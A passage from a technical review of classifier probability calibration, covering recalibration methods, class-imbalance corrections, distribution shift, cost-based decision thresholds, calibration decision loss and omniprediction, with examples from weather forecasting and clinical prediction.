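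This rule gave a lower final log loss than the usual one for two image networks on three datasets, with ten training runs each. On tables of data, such as customer or patient records, it also helped on most of the 65 larger datasets, but the results on smaller ones were noisier. The same paper proves that temperature scaling removes all the calibration error of a linear model if the classes are equally common and the inputs in each class follow normal distributions with the same spread. When one class is rarer, the map also needs a constant like Platt's b, which temperature scaling lacked in the running example.

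### Recent comparisons

*CalArena* is the largest comparison so far, with nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. Berta and colleagues rank methods by how much they improve the Brier score on test data, and report each method's win rate, the share of rival methods it beats. They include leaving the model unchanged as one of the methods.

With two classes, the best methods on average were Platt scaling on the log odds, beta calibration, and quadratic scaling, which adds a squared term to Platt's formula. The benefit of recalibration depended on the type of model. On older models for tabular data, such as random forests and boosted trees, the best method won about 60 percent of its comparisons, and leaving the probabilities unchanged won about 50 percent. On newer tabular models, the best methods won over 70 percent and making no change won under 50 percent. On image models, the best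 method won over 80 percent and making no change won under 20 percent, although there were only 13 such experiments.

Binning methods did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. Centred isotonic regression beat ordinary isotonic regression, which suggests that the flat steps in the ordinary version were part of the problem. With many classes, matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration barely improved on a single temperature. Structured matrix scaling did best on average. It has as many parameters as those two methods but sets its penalties according to the number of classes and held-out cases, so having many parameters isn't harmful if they are suitably penalised.

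Manokhin and Grønhaug tested 21 kinds of model on two-class tabular data and found that Venn-Abers prediction lowered log loss by 14.2 percent on average, compared with 13.7 percent for beta calibration and 9.8 percent for Platt scaling. In *CalArena*, by contrast, Venn-Abers prediction was barely better than leaving the forecasts uncorrected on tabular data. The two results can be reconciled because an average percentage gives a lot of weight to large improvements in poor models, and log loss favours a method that avoids forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. Venn-Abers prediction improved the Brier score in only 54 percent of Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests.

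The two studies also differ on how much recalibration helps strong models. It seldom improved the log loss of Manokhin and Grønhaug's strongest models, including TabICL and CatBoost, perhaps partly because each recalibrated model had fewer training cases, as some were used to fit the map. In *CalArena*, the newer tabular models, including TabICL, gained more clearly than the older ones. For two classes, Platt scaling on the log odds and beta calibration are sensible first choices, and the final test should include the uncorrected model.

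### Rare classes and changed base rates

Engineers cause some miscalibration when they try to compensate for rare events. When events are rare, a model may never predict one at a threshold of 0.5, so many engineers balance the training data. They discard non-events (undersampling), duplicate events (oversampling), or create new events that lie between existing ones (SMOTE). Others give each event a larger weight in the loss.

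All of these raise the probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an event given the inputs equal the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common those inputs are among events than among non-events. Randomly discarding or duplicating cases within a class changes the base rate but not the likelihood ratio. If the base rate was r in the training data and is r′ where the model will be used, the correction is

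new odds = old odds × [r′/(1 − r′)] ÷ [r/(1 − r)].

Suppose someone balances the running example by keeping all 210 events and a random 210 of the non-events. This multiplies the odds by 790/210 = 3.76, so a model that learned the balanced data perfectly would forecast 0.29, 0.62 and 0.85 instead of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. Dividing the odds by 3.76 restores the right values. Weighting each event 3.76 times as heavily in the loss has the same effect and needs the same correction.

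van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured the damage with data on 3,369 premenopausal women who had had surgery for an ovarian tumour, 20 percent of whom had a malignant one. They trained logistic regressions with and without balancing. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 in every case. Without balancing, the log odds were about right. With it, they were too high by 1.32 to 1.50, which means the odds were between 3.7 and 4.5 times too high. The formula predicts a factor of 4.2, because the training set had 2,177 benign tumours and 518 malignant ones.

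Balancing the data helped the model find more cancers at a threshold of 0.5, but lowering the threshold without balancing had a similar effect. The unbalanced model detected about 30 percent of malignant tumours at 0.5. Both balancing the data and lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, led to detection of 69 to 75 percent of malignant tumours and correct identification of 74 to 78 percent of benign ones.

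In simulations with a base rate of 1 percent, balancing the classes raised the log odds by 4.5 or more, close to the 4.6 that the formula predicts. Adding a constant fitted on the original data to the log odds corrected the average error in nearly every scenario. It could not correct the overly extreme forecasts that SMOTE and oversampling produced, or the lower AUC that undersampling often caused by discarding data.

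van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested only logistic regression. For other kinds of model, *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a study of deaths after heart surgery, cites work by Welvaars and others in which resampling sometimes seemed to improve discrimination but often produced models that predicted too many events. Undersampling can still make sense when the full dataset is too large to train on, provided that someone corrects the odds afterwards.

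### When the population changes

Recalibration estimates how often the event occurs at each forecast value in the held-out data. Guo and colleagues state that this assumes the training, held-out and test data come from the same distribution. If those frequencies change after deployment, the recalibration map corrects an error that the model no longer makes.

Hekler and colleagues fitted their corrections on ordinary photographs and tested them on images with 19 types of damage, such as blur, fog and noise, at five levels of severity. For EVA, temperature scaling worsened the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level and by 0.034 at the fifth. The model had been underconfident on clean images, so the correction raised its confidence. But damage lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, so at these levels the uncorrected confidence was already roughly right, and raising it made calibration worse.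 On two other sets of unfamiliar photographs, however, recalibration still helped ResNet and an older vision transformer.

Whether a change can be corrected without new labels depends on what has changed.

If only the base rate changes, so that events become more or less common but look the same as before, the odds formula applies. For a population with a base rate of 0.05, it changes the calibrated forecasts of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 to 0.02, 0.08 and 0.23. The formula does not correct other errors, so any error in the original forecast of 0.90 would carry over into its adjusted value of 0.64.

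Even unlabelled cases can be used to estimate the new base rate. In the running example, 28.6 percent of events and 5.1 percent of non-events are in the top group. If 6.2 percent of people in the new population are in that group, the base rate must be about 0.05. This estimate is noisy, with a standard error of about 0.03 from 1,000 people, but using all three groups or a larger sample would improve it.

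**If only the mix of inputs changes**, and the probability of the event for each set of inputs stays the same, a model that gives the true conditional probabilities remains calibrated, but one that is calibrated only on average may not. Suppose the group given a prediction of 0.30 consists of equal numbers of people with true probabilities of 0.10 and 0.50. If the second type becomes three times as common as the first, the event rate in the group rises to 0.40. Refitting the recalibration map on the old labelled cases can correct this if they are weighted to resemble the new population, here by 0.5 for the first type and 1.5 for the second. This method needs the inputs of the new cases but not their labels, and it fails for kinds of people who were absent from the old data.

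Detecting a change in the relation between inputs and outcome requires new outcomes. For example, if a new treatment halves everyone's risk and the inputs don't record the treatment, the unlabelled cases look the same as before.

Unlabelled data cannot show which of these has happened, and a wrong guess can worsen the miscalibration. In the mammograms Ambinder and colleagues studied, biopsy clips led to more false alarms but not more cancer. Someone who assumed that only the base rate differed would take the extra elevated results as a sign of more cancer and raise the 13.6 percent probability from women with unaltered breasts, although the observed figure for women with a clip was 4.9 percent.

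A small number of new labels can therefore be very useful. Even if there are too few to refit a whole map, there may be enough to estimate one constant to add to the log odds. With 200 labelled cases from a population like the running example's, the standard error of that constant would be about 0.19, or roughly 20 percent of the odds.

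## How a calibrated probability becomes an action

The right action depends on both the calibrated probability and the harm each possible mistake would do. The user has to specify those harms.

### The decision threshold

Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. If the event has probability p, not acting has an expected cost of p × c_FN and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP. Acting is cheaper when

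p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The decision threshold equals the cost ratio, which is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss costs 12 and a false alarm costs 1, the threshold is 1/13, or about 0.077. Doubling both costs leaves the threshold unchanged. The rule assumes that the user can act on everyone above the threshold, which a fixed quota would prevent.

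A threshold of 0.5 is right only when false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. It is the default for two-class models in scikit-learn, but the library's guide *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* warns that it is wrong for most uses. In the guide's insurance example, the best threshold is about 0.02.

The costs in the formula are differences between acting and not acting, so the cost of a miss is what acting would have saved, which may be much less than the harm the event does. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card transaction of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent one loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 0.02x. The cost of a false alarm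 is then 20 + 0.02x, and the cost of a miss is 20 + x. The threshold is 0.155 for a $100 transaction and 0.038 for a $1,000 one, so if the probability of fraud is 0.10, the bank should approve the $100 transaction and refuse the $1,000 one.

Doctors use the same formula with different names for its terms. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone with the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone without it. They warn against using it when the "disease" is the outcome that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot in a patient who has already had one.

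Suppose that anticoagulant drugs prevent 80 percent of second clots and cause serious bleeding in 4 percent of patients, and that a bleed is as bad as a clot. Treating 100 patients who each have a 10 percent risk of another clot prevents 8 clots and causes 4 bleeds, so treatment is worthwhile. The break-even risk is 0.04/0.80, or 5 percent. Including the patients' 10 percent risk in the benefit as well would wrongly give a threshold of 0.04/(0.80 × 0.10), or 50 percent. Comparing their risk with that threshold counts the risk twice and rules out a useful treatment. For a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot, the correct threshold is 10 percent.

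### Several actions, and paying for more information

With more than two actions or classes, the user calculates the expected loss of each action and chooses the action with the lowest. An action's expected loss is the sum, over the classes, of each class's probability times the loss from taking that action when that class is the true one. Elkan points out that the best action may be one that suits an unlikely class.

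Abstaining is another possible action. Suppose the user whose misses cost 12 can refer a case to an expert who is always right, at a cost of 0.5. Referral has a lower expected cost than not acting when p is above 0.5/12 = 0.042, and a lower expected cost than acting when p is below 0.5.

Most sources of extra information make mistakes. Suppose a test costs 0.1, detects 90 percent of events and clears 90 percent of non-events, and the user acts only on a positive result. The expected costs are

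- not acting: 12p
- testing first: 0.1 + 12 × 0.1p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.2 + 1.1p
- acting without a test: 1 − p

Testing has the lowest expected loss when the probability is between 0.018 and 0.38. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived these two limits for doctors in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* and called them the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold. Outside this range, the test is not worth doing, because the probability is already low enough to do nothing or high enough to treat.

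Their model gives the test a fixed error rate. But many tests return a number, and the doctor can choose the cutoff for a positive result. A patient who already has a high probability of disease should need weaker evidence for treatment than a patient with a low one. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that ignoring this choice makes tests look less useful than they are, so the model recommends too few tests.

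### Costs in the running example

Three users now act on the same 1,000 forecasts, with no test available. The "expected" column shows the total cost each user would calculate by treating the original forecasts of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.90 as calibrated.

| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold | Original forecasts, expected | Original forecasts, actual | Recalibrated forecasts | Base rate for everyone |
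|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.077 | 580 | 970 | 790 | 790 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 130 | 190 | 190 | 210 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 150 | 270 | 210 | 210 |

The first user does not act on the 600 people forecast at 0.05 and misses 60 events, which cost 720. The 250 false alarms in the other two groups bring the total to 970. After recalibration, the low group's forecast is 0.10, which is above the threshold. The user now acts on everyone, and the resulting 790 false alarms cost 790.

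The third user, by contrast, acts too often. Acting on the 100 people forecast at 0.90 produces 40 false alarms, and the user misses 150 events elsewhere. With a loss of 3 per false alarm and 1 per missed event, the total is 270. If the forecast for that group were 0.60, the user would act on nobody and miss all 210 events, for a total loss of 210.

Recalibration changes none of the second user's actions, because no forecast crosses 0.5. It does correct the user's cost estimate, which was 130 when the actual cost was 190.

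The first and third users would have done better with no classifier than with the original forecasts. Forecasting the base rate of 0.21 for everyone would have given them losses of 790 and 210, respectively. Recalibration removes that harm but does no better than the base rate for them, because all three corrected forecasts fall on the same side of each user's threshold. For users choosing between these two actions, the recalibrated classifier beats the base rate only when the threshold is between 0.10 and 0.60.

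The test described above would help the first user much more than recalibration does. If it is equally accurate in every group, testing the low and middle groups and acting on the top group costs 385. The original forecasts lead to the same choices, because 0.05 and 0.30 are also between the two limits.

### Two guarantees of perfect calibration

The actual and expected costs agree after recalibration, and this holds for any set of actions. Let C(a, y) be the cost of action a when the outcome is y. A user who trusts the forecast p calculates an expected cost for each action,

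p × C(a, 1) + (1 − p) × C(a, 0),

and chooses the action with the lowest.

If the model is perfectly calibrated, a fraction p of the cases with forecast p are events. The average cost of any action over these cases therefore equals the expression above. Averaging over all forecast values shows that the user's average cost equals the expected cost. Gopalan and colleagues call this guarantee "no surprises".

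Their second guarantee, "no regrets", is that no other rule using only the forecast has a lower average loss. Any such rule must choose an action for the cases with forecast p, and the user has already chosen the one with the lowest average loss for those cases.

The converse also holds. If the event's frequency among the cases forecast at p is not p, a user whose threshold lies between p and that frequency will take the wrong action in those cases. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves a version of this equivalence for long sequences of forecasts. It also shows that a user's regret is the calibration error in the decomposition of a proper score, where the score is the user's resulting cost. For the first user in the table, that error is 970 − 790 = 180.

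### What calibration leaves open

Both guarantees can hold for uninformative forecasts, such as always predicting the base rate. A forecaster can even have a good long-run calibration record without knowing anything about the events. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster can be sure of becoming calibrated whatever the outcomes are. The method chooses forecasts partly at random and corrects for its past errors.

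The guarantees also hold only relative to others who see the same number. Suppose again that the 300 people at 0.30 are an even mix of true probabilities 0.10 and 0.50. A user who loses 3 for each miss and 2 for each false alarm has a threshold of 0.40, so they act on none of the 300 and lose 270 from the 90 misses. Someone who could tell the two halves apart would act on the 0.50 half and lose 195.

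The proof assumes that an action has the same costs for every case with the same forecast, which is not true of the bank's transactions. Suppose equal numbers of $100 and $1,000 transactions receive a fraud forecast of 0.10, and 18 percent of the small ones and 2 percent of the large ones are fraudulent. The forecast is calibrated, but the bank gets both decisions wrong. It approves the small transactions, whose fraud rate is above their threshold of 0.155, and refuses the large ones, whose fraud rate is below their threshold of 0.038. When costs vary with the case, the forecasts need to be calibrated at each level of cost.

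### Calibration decision loss

No real model is perfectly calibrated, so a developer who doesn't know who will use a model may want to know how much miscalibration could increase any user's loss. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) defines the calibration decision loss (CDL) as the most that any user's average loss would fall if every forecast were replaced with the observed frequency among the cases that received it. The maximum is taken over all possible users, with any number of actions and with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

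On this scale, the 12-to-1 user in the running example loses 0.015 per case and the user with costly false alarms loses 0.02. A user with only two actions can lose at most about 0.033, but users with a third action can lose more. For one hypothetical user, doing nothing costs 1 if the event occurs, full treatment costs 1 if it does not, and a mild precaution costs 0.11 if the event occurs and 0.05 if it does not. Using the original forecasts, this user does nothing at 0.05 and gives full treatment at 0.90, when the precaution would have been better for both groups. The total cost is 120 instead of 63, a loss of 0.058 per case, which is close to the CDL of 0.06.

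The CDL happens to equal the ECE here, but in general Hu and Wu prove only that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The upper bound holds because replacing the forecast p with the true frequency o changes the expected loss of any action by at most |p − o|. The user's chosen action may therefore look better than it is by up to that amount, and the best action may look worse than it is by up to the same amount. The lower bound comes from a user who has to announce a probability and whose loss is the Brier score. Announcing the forecast instead of the true frequency raises that user's expected loss by the squared calibration error, which is 0.0105 in the running example and is never less than ECE².

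ECE can greatly overstate the harm. Suppose 10,000 cases fall into 100 equal groups with frequencies spread evenly from 0.01 to 1, and each forecast is 0.01 too high. (The last forecast is slightly above 1, which doesn't affect the argument.) The ECE is 0.01, but by Hu and Wu's bounds the CDL is between 0.0001 and 0.0008. A small error matters only if it moves the forecast across a point where the user would change actions, and for a user with two actions that happens in only one or two groups.

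The distance from calibration has the opposite fault. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) describes an event that occurs in three quarters of cases. In a version of its example, the model gives 0.749 to every case where the event occurs and 0.751 to every case where it doesn't. The distance is tiny, as it was for the forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501, but a user who acts only when the probability is above 0.75 takes the wrong action every time.

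### Why CDL is hard to estimate

CDL, like ECE, is hard to estimate because most models give nearly every case its own forecast. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, consider a perfectly calibrated model whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any finite sample, some reinterpretation turns each forecast into the outcome that followed it. This cuts the Brier score from at least 1/9 to zero, so the sample CDL is at least 1/9 however large the sample is, even though the true CDL is 0.

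A better estimator would not solve the problem. Gopalan and colleagues compare two populations. In the first, each case with forecast p has its own independent chance p of being an event. In the second, a single draw with probability p determines the outcome of every case with that forecast. The first population is calibrated and the second is usually far from it, but their samples can't be told apart until some forecast value appears twice. With enough possible values, a sample of any given size may contain no repeats.

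Allowing only gentle reinterpretations of forecasts, as the smooth calibration error does, doesn't help either, because a user's action changes abruptly at the threshold. Tiny adjustments to forecasts near the threshold can still produce any pattern of actions.

### Reinterpretations that keep the order

Rossellini and colleagues suggest allowing only monotone reinterpretations, in which raising the forecast never lowers the reinterpreted probability. They argue that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain was between 20 and 50 percent. With this restriction, a user with two actions can only move the cut-off between them, which rules out many patterns of actions across the forecasts in a sample. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed to estimate this restricted CDL to within ε grows roughly as 1/ε², however many different forecasts the model gives.

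Moving a cut-off from 0.077 to 0.04 affects only the people with forecasts between those values, so the average error over that interval is what matters. Rossellini and colleagues therefore define the cutoff calibration error as

the largest value, over all intervals, of |average of (y − p) × [1 if p is in the interval, 0 otherwise]|.

In the running example, an interval containing only the low group gives 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and one containing only the top group also gives 0.03. An interval containing all three gives 0, because the errors cancel. The cutoff calibration error is therefore 0.03.

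If the losses from the two kinds of error are scaled to add up to one, the gain from any monotone reinterpretation is at most twice the cutoff calibration error. This bound is 0.06 here, and the largest actual gain is 0.03. The estimate is fairly precise in practice, with a standard error of about 0.012 for a single fixed interval in 1,000 cases. The formal guarantee is much weaker, requiring about 5 million cases to ensure with 95 percent confidence that the estimate is within 0.01 of the truth.

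Bairaktari and colleagues object that monotone reinterpretations detect only a general upward or downward bias and miss problems such as overconfidence. This seems too strong, because the forecasts in the running example are too extreme at both ends, and the correction to 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 is monotone. The objection does hold for a model that ranks some groups in the wrong order, because no monotone map can correct the order.

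Their own solution keeps every reinterpretation but changes how people use the forecasts. The user rounds each forecast, which puts the cases into bins, and acts on the rounded value. A simple version uses a number of bins close to the cube root of the sample size, which is 10 for 1,000 cases. Their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss, needs fewer cases for the same precision. Rounding can hide differences that matter to users with extreme thresholds. With ten bins and rounding down, forecasts of 0.01 and 0.09 both become 0, although they are on opposite sides of a 0.077 threshold.

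Restricting recalibration to monotone maps helps a developer with many unknown users. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a single isotonic regression does about as well for every user as the best monotone map for that user. The developer can therefore recalibrate once, without knowing any user's loss function.

A user who knows the costs can compare actions on held-out data instead of considering the worst case. For the 12-to-1 user, acting on the low group saves 180, with a standard error of about 96. There were 60 events among the 600 people in this group, and acting breaks even at 46. The 1,000 cases are strong evidence that 0.05 is too low for this group, but much weaker evidence that its true rate is above 0.077.

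## Why the probability is kept apart from the choice of action

A user who knows the costs of errors can turn a probability into an action. Many classifiers report only a label, which means that someone has already chosen the threshold. The argument for reporting the probability has four premises:

1. The costs of errors differ between users.
2. Costs can change after training.
3. The people who build a model often have neither the knowledge nor the authority to set the costs.
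4. A label fixed in advance discards information that later users need.

If the consequences of errors vary between users and the modeller doesn't know them, no threshold built into the model will suit everyone. If reducing the probability to a label also discards information, users can't always correct an unsuitable threshold afterwards.

Harrell's *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017) calls classification a premature decision that "usurps the decision maker in specifying costs of wrong decisions". A classification rule needs reworking whenever those costs change, whereas any decision maker can use a prediction. The scikit-learn guide likewise treats estimating the chance of rain tomorrow as a statistical problem and deciding whether to take an umbrella as a decision problem.

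### What a shared label costs

Suppose the developer in the running example recalibrates its forecasts to 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 but gives users only a label. The table compares four users' losses when they act only on people labelled "yes" with their losses when they apply their own thresholds to the probabilities.

| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | User's threshold | Probabilities | Label cut at 0.5 | Label cut at 0.077 |
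|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.077 | 790 | 1,840 | 790 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 490 | 640 | 790 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 190 | 190 | 790 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 210 | 270 | 2,370 |

With the cut at 0.5, only the 100 people in the top group get a "yes". The user whose misses cost 12 each then misses 150 events, at a cost of 1,800, plus 40 for false alarms. Moving the cut to 0.077 suits that user, but everyone then gets a "yes", and the cost to the user whose false alarms cost 3 each is 2,370 instead of 210.

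Some of this loss comes from following the label, and a well-informed user could avoid it. Of the 900 people labelled "no" at the 0.5 cut, 150 have the event, or 16.7 percent. If the first user knew this, they would act on everyone, for a total loss of 790. If the last user knew that only 60 percent of the "yes" group have the event, they would act on nobody, for a total loss of 210.

The user with a threshold of 0.20 can't recover in this way. The "no" group's event rate of 16.7 percent is too low to justify acting on it, so 640 is the best this user can do. To get down to 490, the user would have to distinguish people with a probability of 0.30 from those with a probability of 0.10, but both are labeled "no".

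### One predictor for many losses

A modeller who knew one user's loss function could also train a decision rule for that user directly on all the inputs, and this rule might beat any rule based on general-purpose probabilities. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which it can't do much better.

An omnipredictor is a single predictor f that competes with every rule in a chosen class C, for every loss function in a chosen family. For each loss ℓ, there must be a function k that turns the forecast into an action so that

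average of ℓ(y, k(f(x))) ≤ average of ℓ(y, c(x)) + δ, for every rule c in C,

where δ is a small error. The best rival rule c can be different for each loss. But the modeller trains f only once, without knowing the loss, and k uses nothing except the forecast. In the paper's construction, k is essentially the usual calculation of treating the forecast as the true probability and choosing the action with the lowest expected loss.

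The true conditional probabilities would pass this test for any class and any loss, but in general nobody can learn them from data. Calibration is easier to achieve, but it guarantees a pass only against competing rules that use the forecast but not the inputs. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) credits this result to Foster and Vohra.

A standard linear model can also fail to serve users with different thresholds. Suppose the event has probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs are between 0.1 and 1. A user with a threshold of 0.5 should act when x₁ is greater than x₂, while a user with a threshold of 0.2 should act when 4x₁ is greater than x₂. The two boundaries are straight lines with different slopes, so moving the cutoff on one linear score can't produce both. Platt scaling and isotonic regression don't help, because they never reverse the order of two cases.

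The condition that does work is multicalibration, which comes from research on fairness. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) describes it informally as a requirement that forecasts be unbiased given both the forecast itself and membership in any of a large collection of overlapping groups. Gopalan and colleagues express it as a covariance. Put all cases with the same forecast into one group, and let the forecast be the event's frequency in that group. In its simplest form, multicalibration for the class C requires that within every group

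|Cov(c(x), y)| ≤ α, for every rule c in C,

where α is small. This means that among people with the same forecast, no rule in the class says much more about who will have the event.

The forecast of 0.30 for the 300 people can fail this test. Suppose again that half have a true probability of 0.10 and half 0.50, and that C includes a rule that acts only on the second half. The covariance is then 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.10. Splitting the group into forecasts of 0.10 and 0.50 reduces the covariance to zero. The same split would also lower losses for the earlier user with a threshold of 0.40.

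The proof that multicalibration gives an omnipredictor takes one group with forecast p, and any rule in C, and simplifies the rule in three steps:

1. Replace the rule's actions with two averages, one over the events and one over the non-events. This can't raise the expected loss if the loss is convex, meaning that a compromise between two actions never costs more than the average of the two.
2. Replace both averages with the rule's average action over the whole group. The covariance is close to zero, so the two averages were already almost equal, and the loss barely changes as long as it doesn't jump when the action changes slightly.
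3. The rule now takes the same action for everyone in the group. The best such action is the one a user would choose by trusting p.

For example, if a yes/no rule acts on 20 percent of a group and its covariance with the outcome is zero, it catches 20 percent of the group's events, as random selection would on average. Acting on everyone or on nobody is then at least as good.

The guarantee doesn't extend to all non-convex losses, or to every rule made by putting a cutoff on a score in C, unless C already includes the resulting yes/no rule. Training also requires an algorithm that can find a rule somewhat better than guessing whenever C contains a good one. The modeller uses this algorithm to keep dividing groups in which some rule still correlates with the outcome.

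Isotonic recalibration needs only held-out forecasts and outcomes, but its guarantee is weaker because it covers only comparisons with other non-decreasing maps. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under every proper loss, the isotonic curve's total loss on the data used for fitting is no higher than that of any other non-decreasing map.

The proof works because a proper loss never gets worse in expectation when a forecast moves closer to the event's frequency. Suppose two neighbouring held-out cases have forecasts of 0.40 and 0.50 and outcomes of 1 and 0. A non-decreasing map might change the forecasts to 0.30 and 0.60. Giving both cases 0.50 instead moves the first closer to 1 and the second closer to 0, so it can't hurt any user. Pool-adjacent-violators only pools neighbours that are in the wrong order, so every step it takes is safe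 in this way. But isotonic regression could never separate the two halves of the group at 0.30.

### Practice in weather forecasting

Meteorologists have long published the chance of rain and let the public decide whether to carry an umbrella. They analyse such choices with the cost-loss model, in which protection costs C whether or not the event happens, and an event without protection costs L. A false alarm costs C and a miss costs an extra L − C, so the probability threshold for taking protection is C/(C + L − C), or C/L. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives 0.1 as a typical C/L for users of weather warnings.

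NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* explains that this favours ensemble forecasts because they provide a probability. Each user can act at the probability that matches their own cost-loss ratio, while someone with a single yes/no forecast can only follow it. ECMWF's *Decisions decisions* compares two European forecasts and reports that the ensemble was worth more than the single high-resolution forecast at every cost-loss ratio.

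Probabilities also allow intermediate actions. Odbert (2022) illustrates this with fog at Heathrow airport. A yes/no forecast leads to one of two landing rates, 44 or 27 aircraft an hour. If the forecast gives a probability of fog, controllers could also choose 38 or 30.

There is evidence that people want different probability thresholds for different decisions. In *Understanding how forecast users make decisions*, Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues identified how likely warm, dry weather had to be for 74 people to go to the beach in five days' time, and how likely dangerous winds the next day had to be for them to leave a campsite. Participants would generally leave the campsite at a lower probability than they would go to the beach (Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues, 2020). In a later presentation, Rodwell (2021) summarised the view of hedge-fund managers as "Tell us your probability, not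 your action!"

Even users with identical costs may need different thresholds. Stephenson considers a month of daily forecasts in which one damaging event is expected and protection costs a tenth of the loss the event would cause. For a forecasting system of fixed skill, the average monthly loss is lowest when warnings go out on 8 percent of the days without an event. But a user who mainly wants to avoid a very bad month does best at 23 percent. A forecaster who issued only yes/no warnings would have to choose which user's threshold to apply.

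### Practice in medicine

Current guidance on clinical prediction models also treats the threshold as separate from the model. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that the threshold should come from medical considerations, not a statistical search. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and can help doctors choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A commonly recommended threshold is 10 percent, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one performed on a woman with cancer. When researchers asked clinicians from several countries which thresholds were reasonable, the answers ranged from 5 to 40 percent. The acceptable number of needless operations is 19 at the 5 percent threshold and 1.5 at 40 percent.

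The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends that every evaluation include the AUC, a calibration plot, the distribution of predicted probabilities for each outcome, and a measure of clinical utility. The utility measure is needed because good discrimination and calibration don't show that a model improves a particular decision.

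Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, show that a threshold taken from the data can be far from one based on the consequences of the decision. They estimate that severe illness or death follows 95 percent of missed ovarian cancers, 15 percent of detected ones and 5 percent of needless operations. Detecting a cancer therefore lowers the risk of severe illness or death by 80 percentage points, which is 16 times the harm of a false alarm, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6 percent. The threshold that minimises the number of errors in their data is 31 percent.

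| Threshold | Cancers missed per 100 women | False alarms per 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | 1 | 23 |
| 31 percent | 5 | 9 |

If a missed cancer is as bad as 16 false alarms, the higher threshold does more than twice as much harm as the lower one, although it makes fewer errors. The modeller who chose it would have assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the two kinds of error are equally bad.

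Thresholds also change while models stay in use. Wynants and colleagues report that American cardiology guidelines lowered the thresholds for preventing cardiovascular disease in 2013, and that a later guideline from the US Preventive Services Task Force raised them. Doctors can compare the same estimated risk with either threshold, but a label based on one guideline would be out of date under the other. They also note that doctors' judgements of outcomes tend to differ from those of patients, whose views matter more. This is a reason to doubt the modeller's authority to set a threshold, even when the modeller is a doctor.

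Separation works as intended only if the probabilities are right. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women and found 23 percent more cancers than it predicted. For a user who considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff that minimized loss in these data was 6 percent, not the theoretical 10 percent. Steele (2019) describes offshore operators with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 who did best by postponing work when more than 5 of 24 ensemble members predicted bad weather, a cutoff of about 0.2. This suggests the raw share of ensemble members overstated the risk. Recalibrating the probabilities can fix the problem for every user, while moving the cutoff fixes it for only one.

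### Practical objections

One common objection is that people misread probabilities or don't want them. The US National Academies cite a survey in which most customers of the National Weather Service wanted information about uncertainty but were significantly less interested in probabilities. The event itself also needs explaining, as Marsh (2007) does in *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?*

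These are good reasons to present probabilities carefully, but a bare label would not tell users how uncertain the forecast is. The National Weather Service offers a compromise, using "slight chance" for 20 percent, "chance" for 30 to 50 percent and "likely" for 60 or 70 percent. The words lose some detail but leave the choice of action to the reader. Some evidence also suggests that numbers help people with training. In *The Effect of Probabilistic Information on Threshold Forecasts* (Joslyn, Pak and colleagues, 2007), participants decided when to post warnings of high winds. When they were given explicit probabilities, they posted fewer warnings when high winds were unlikely and more when high winds were likely. The study had only ten participants, all students of atmospheric science, so the result may not apply to the public.

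Organisations often need uniform rules. A hospital can't negotiate a threshold with every patient in an emergency, and Wynants and colleagues accept that risk groups tied to recommendations are useful there. But the hospital can set the rule itself and apply it to the probability. If its policy changes, only the threshold has to change, and scikit-learn lets developers do this without refitting the model. However, *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* warns that memorable cutoffs, such as a blood creatinine level of 3.5 mg/dL in two intensive-care scores, simplify decisions but can expose patients to extra risk when the best threshold lies elsewhere.

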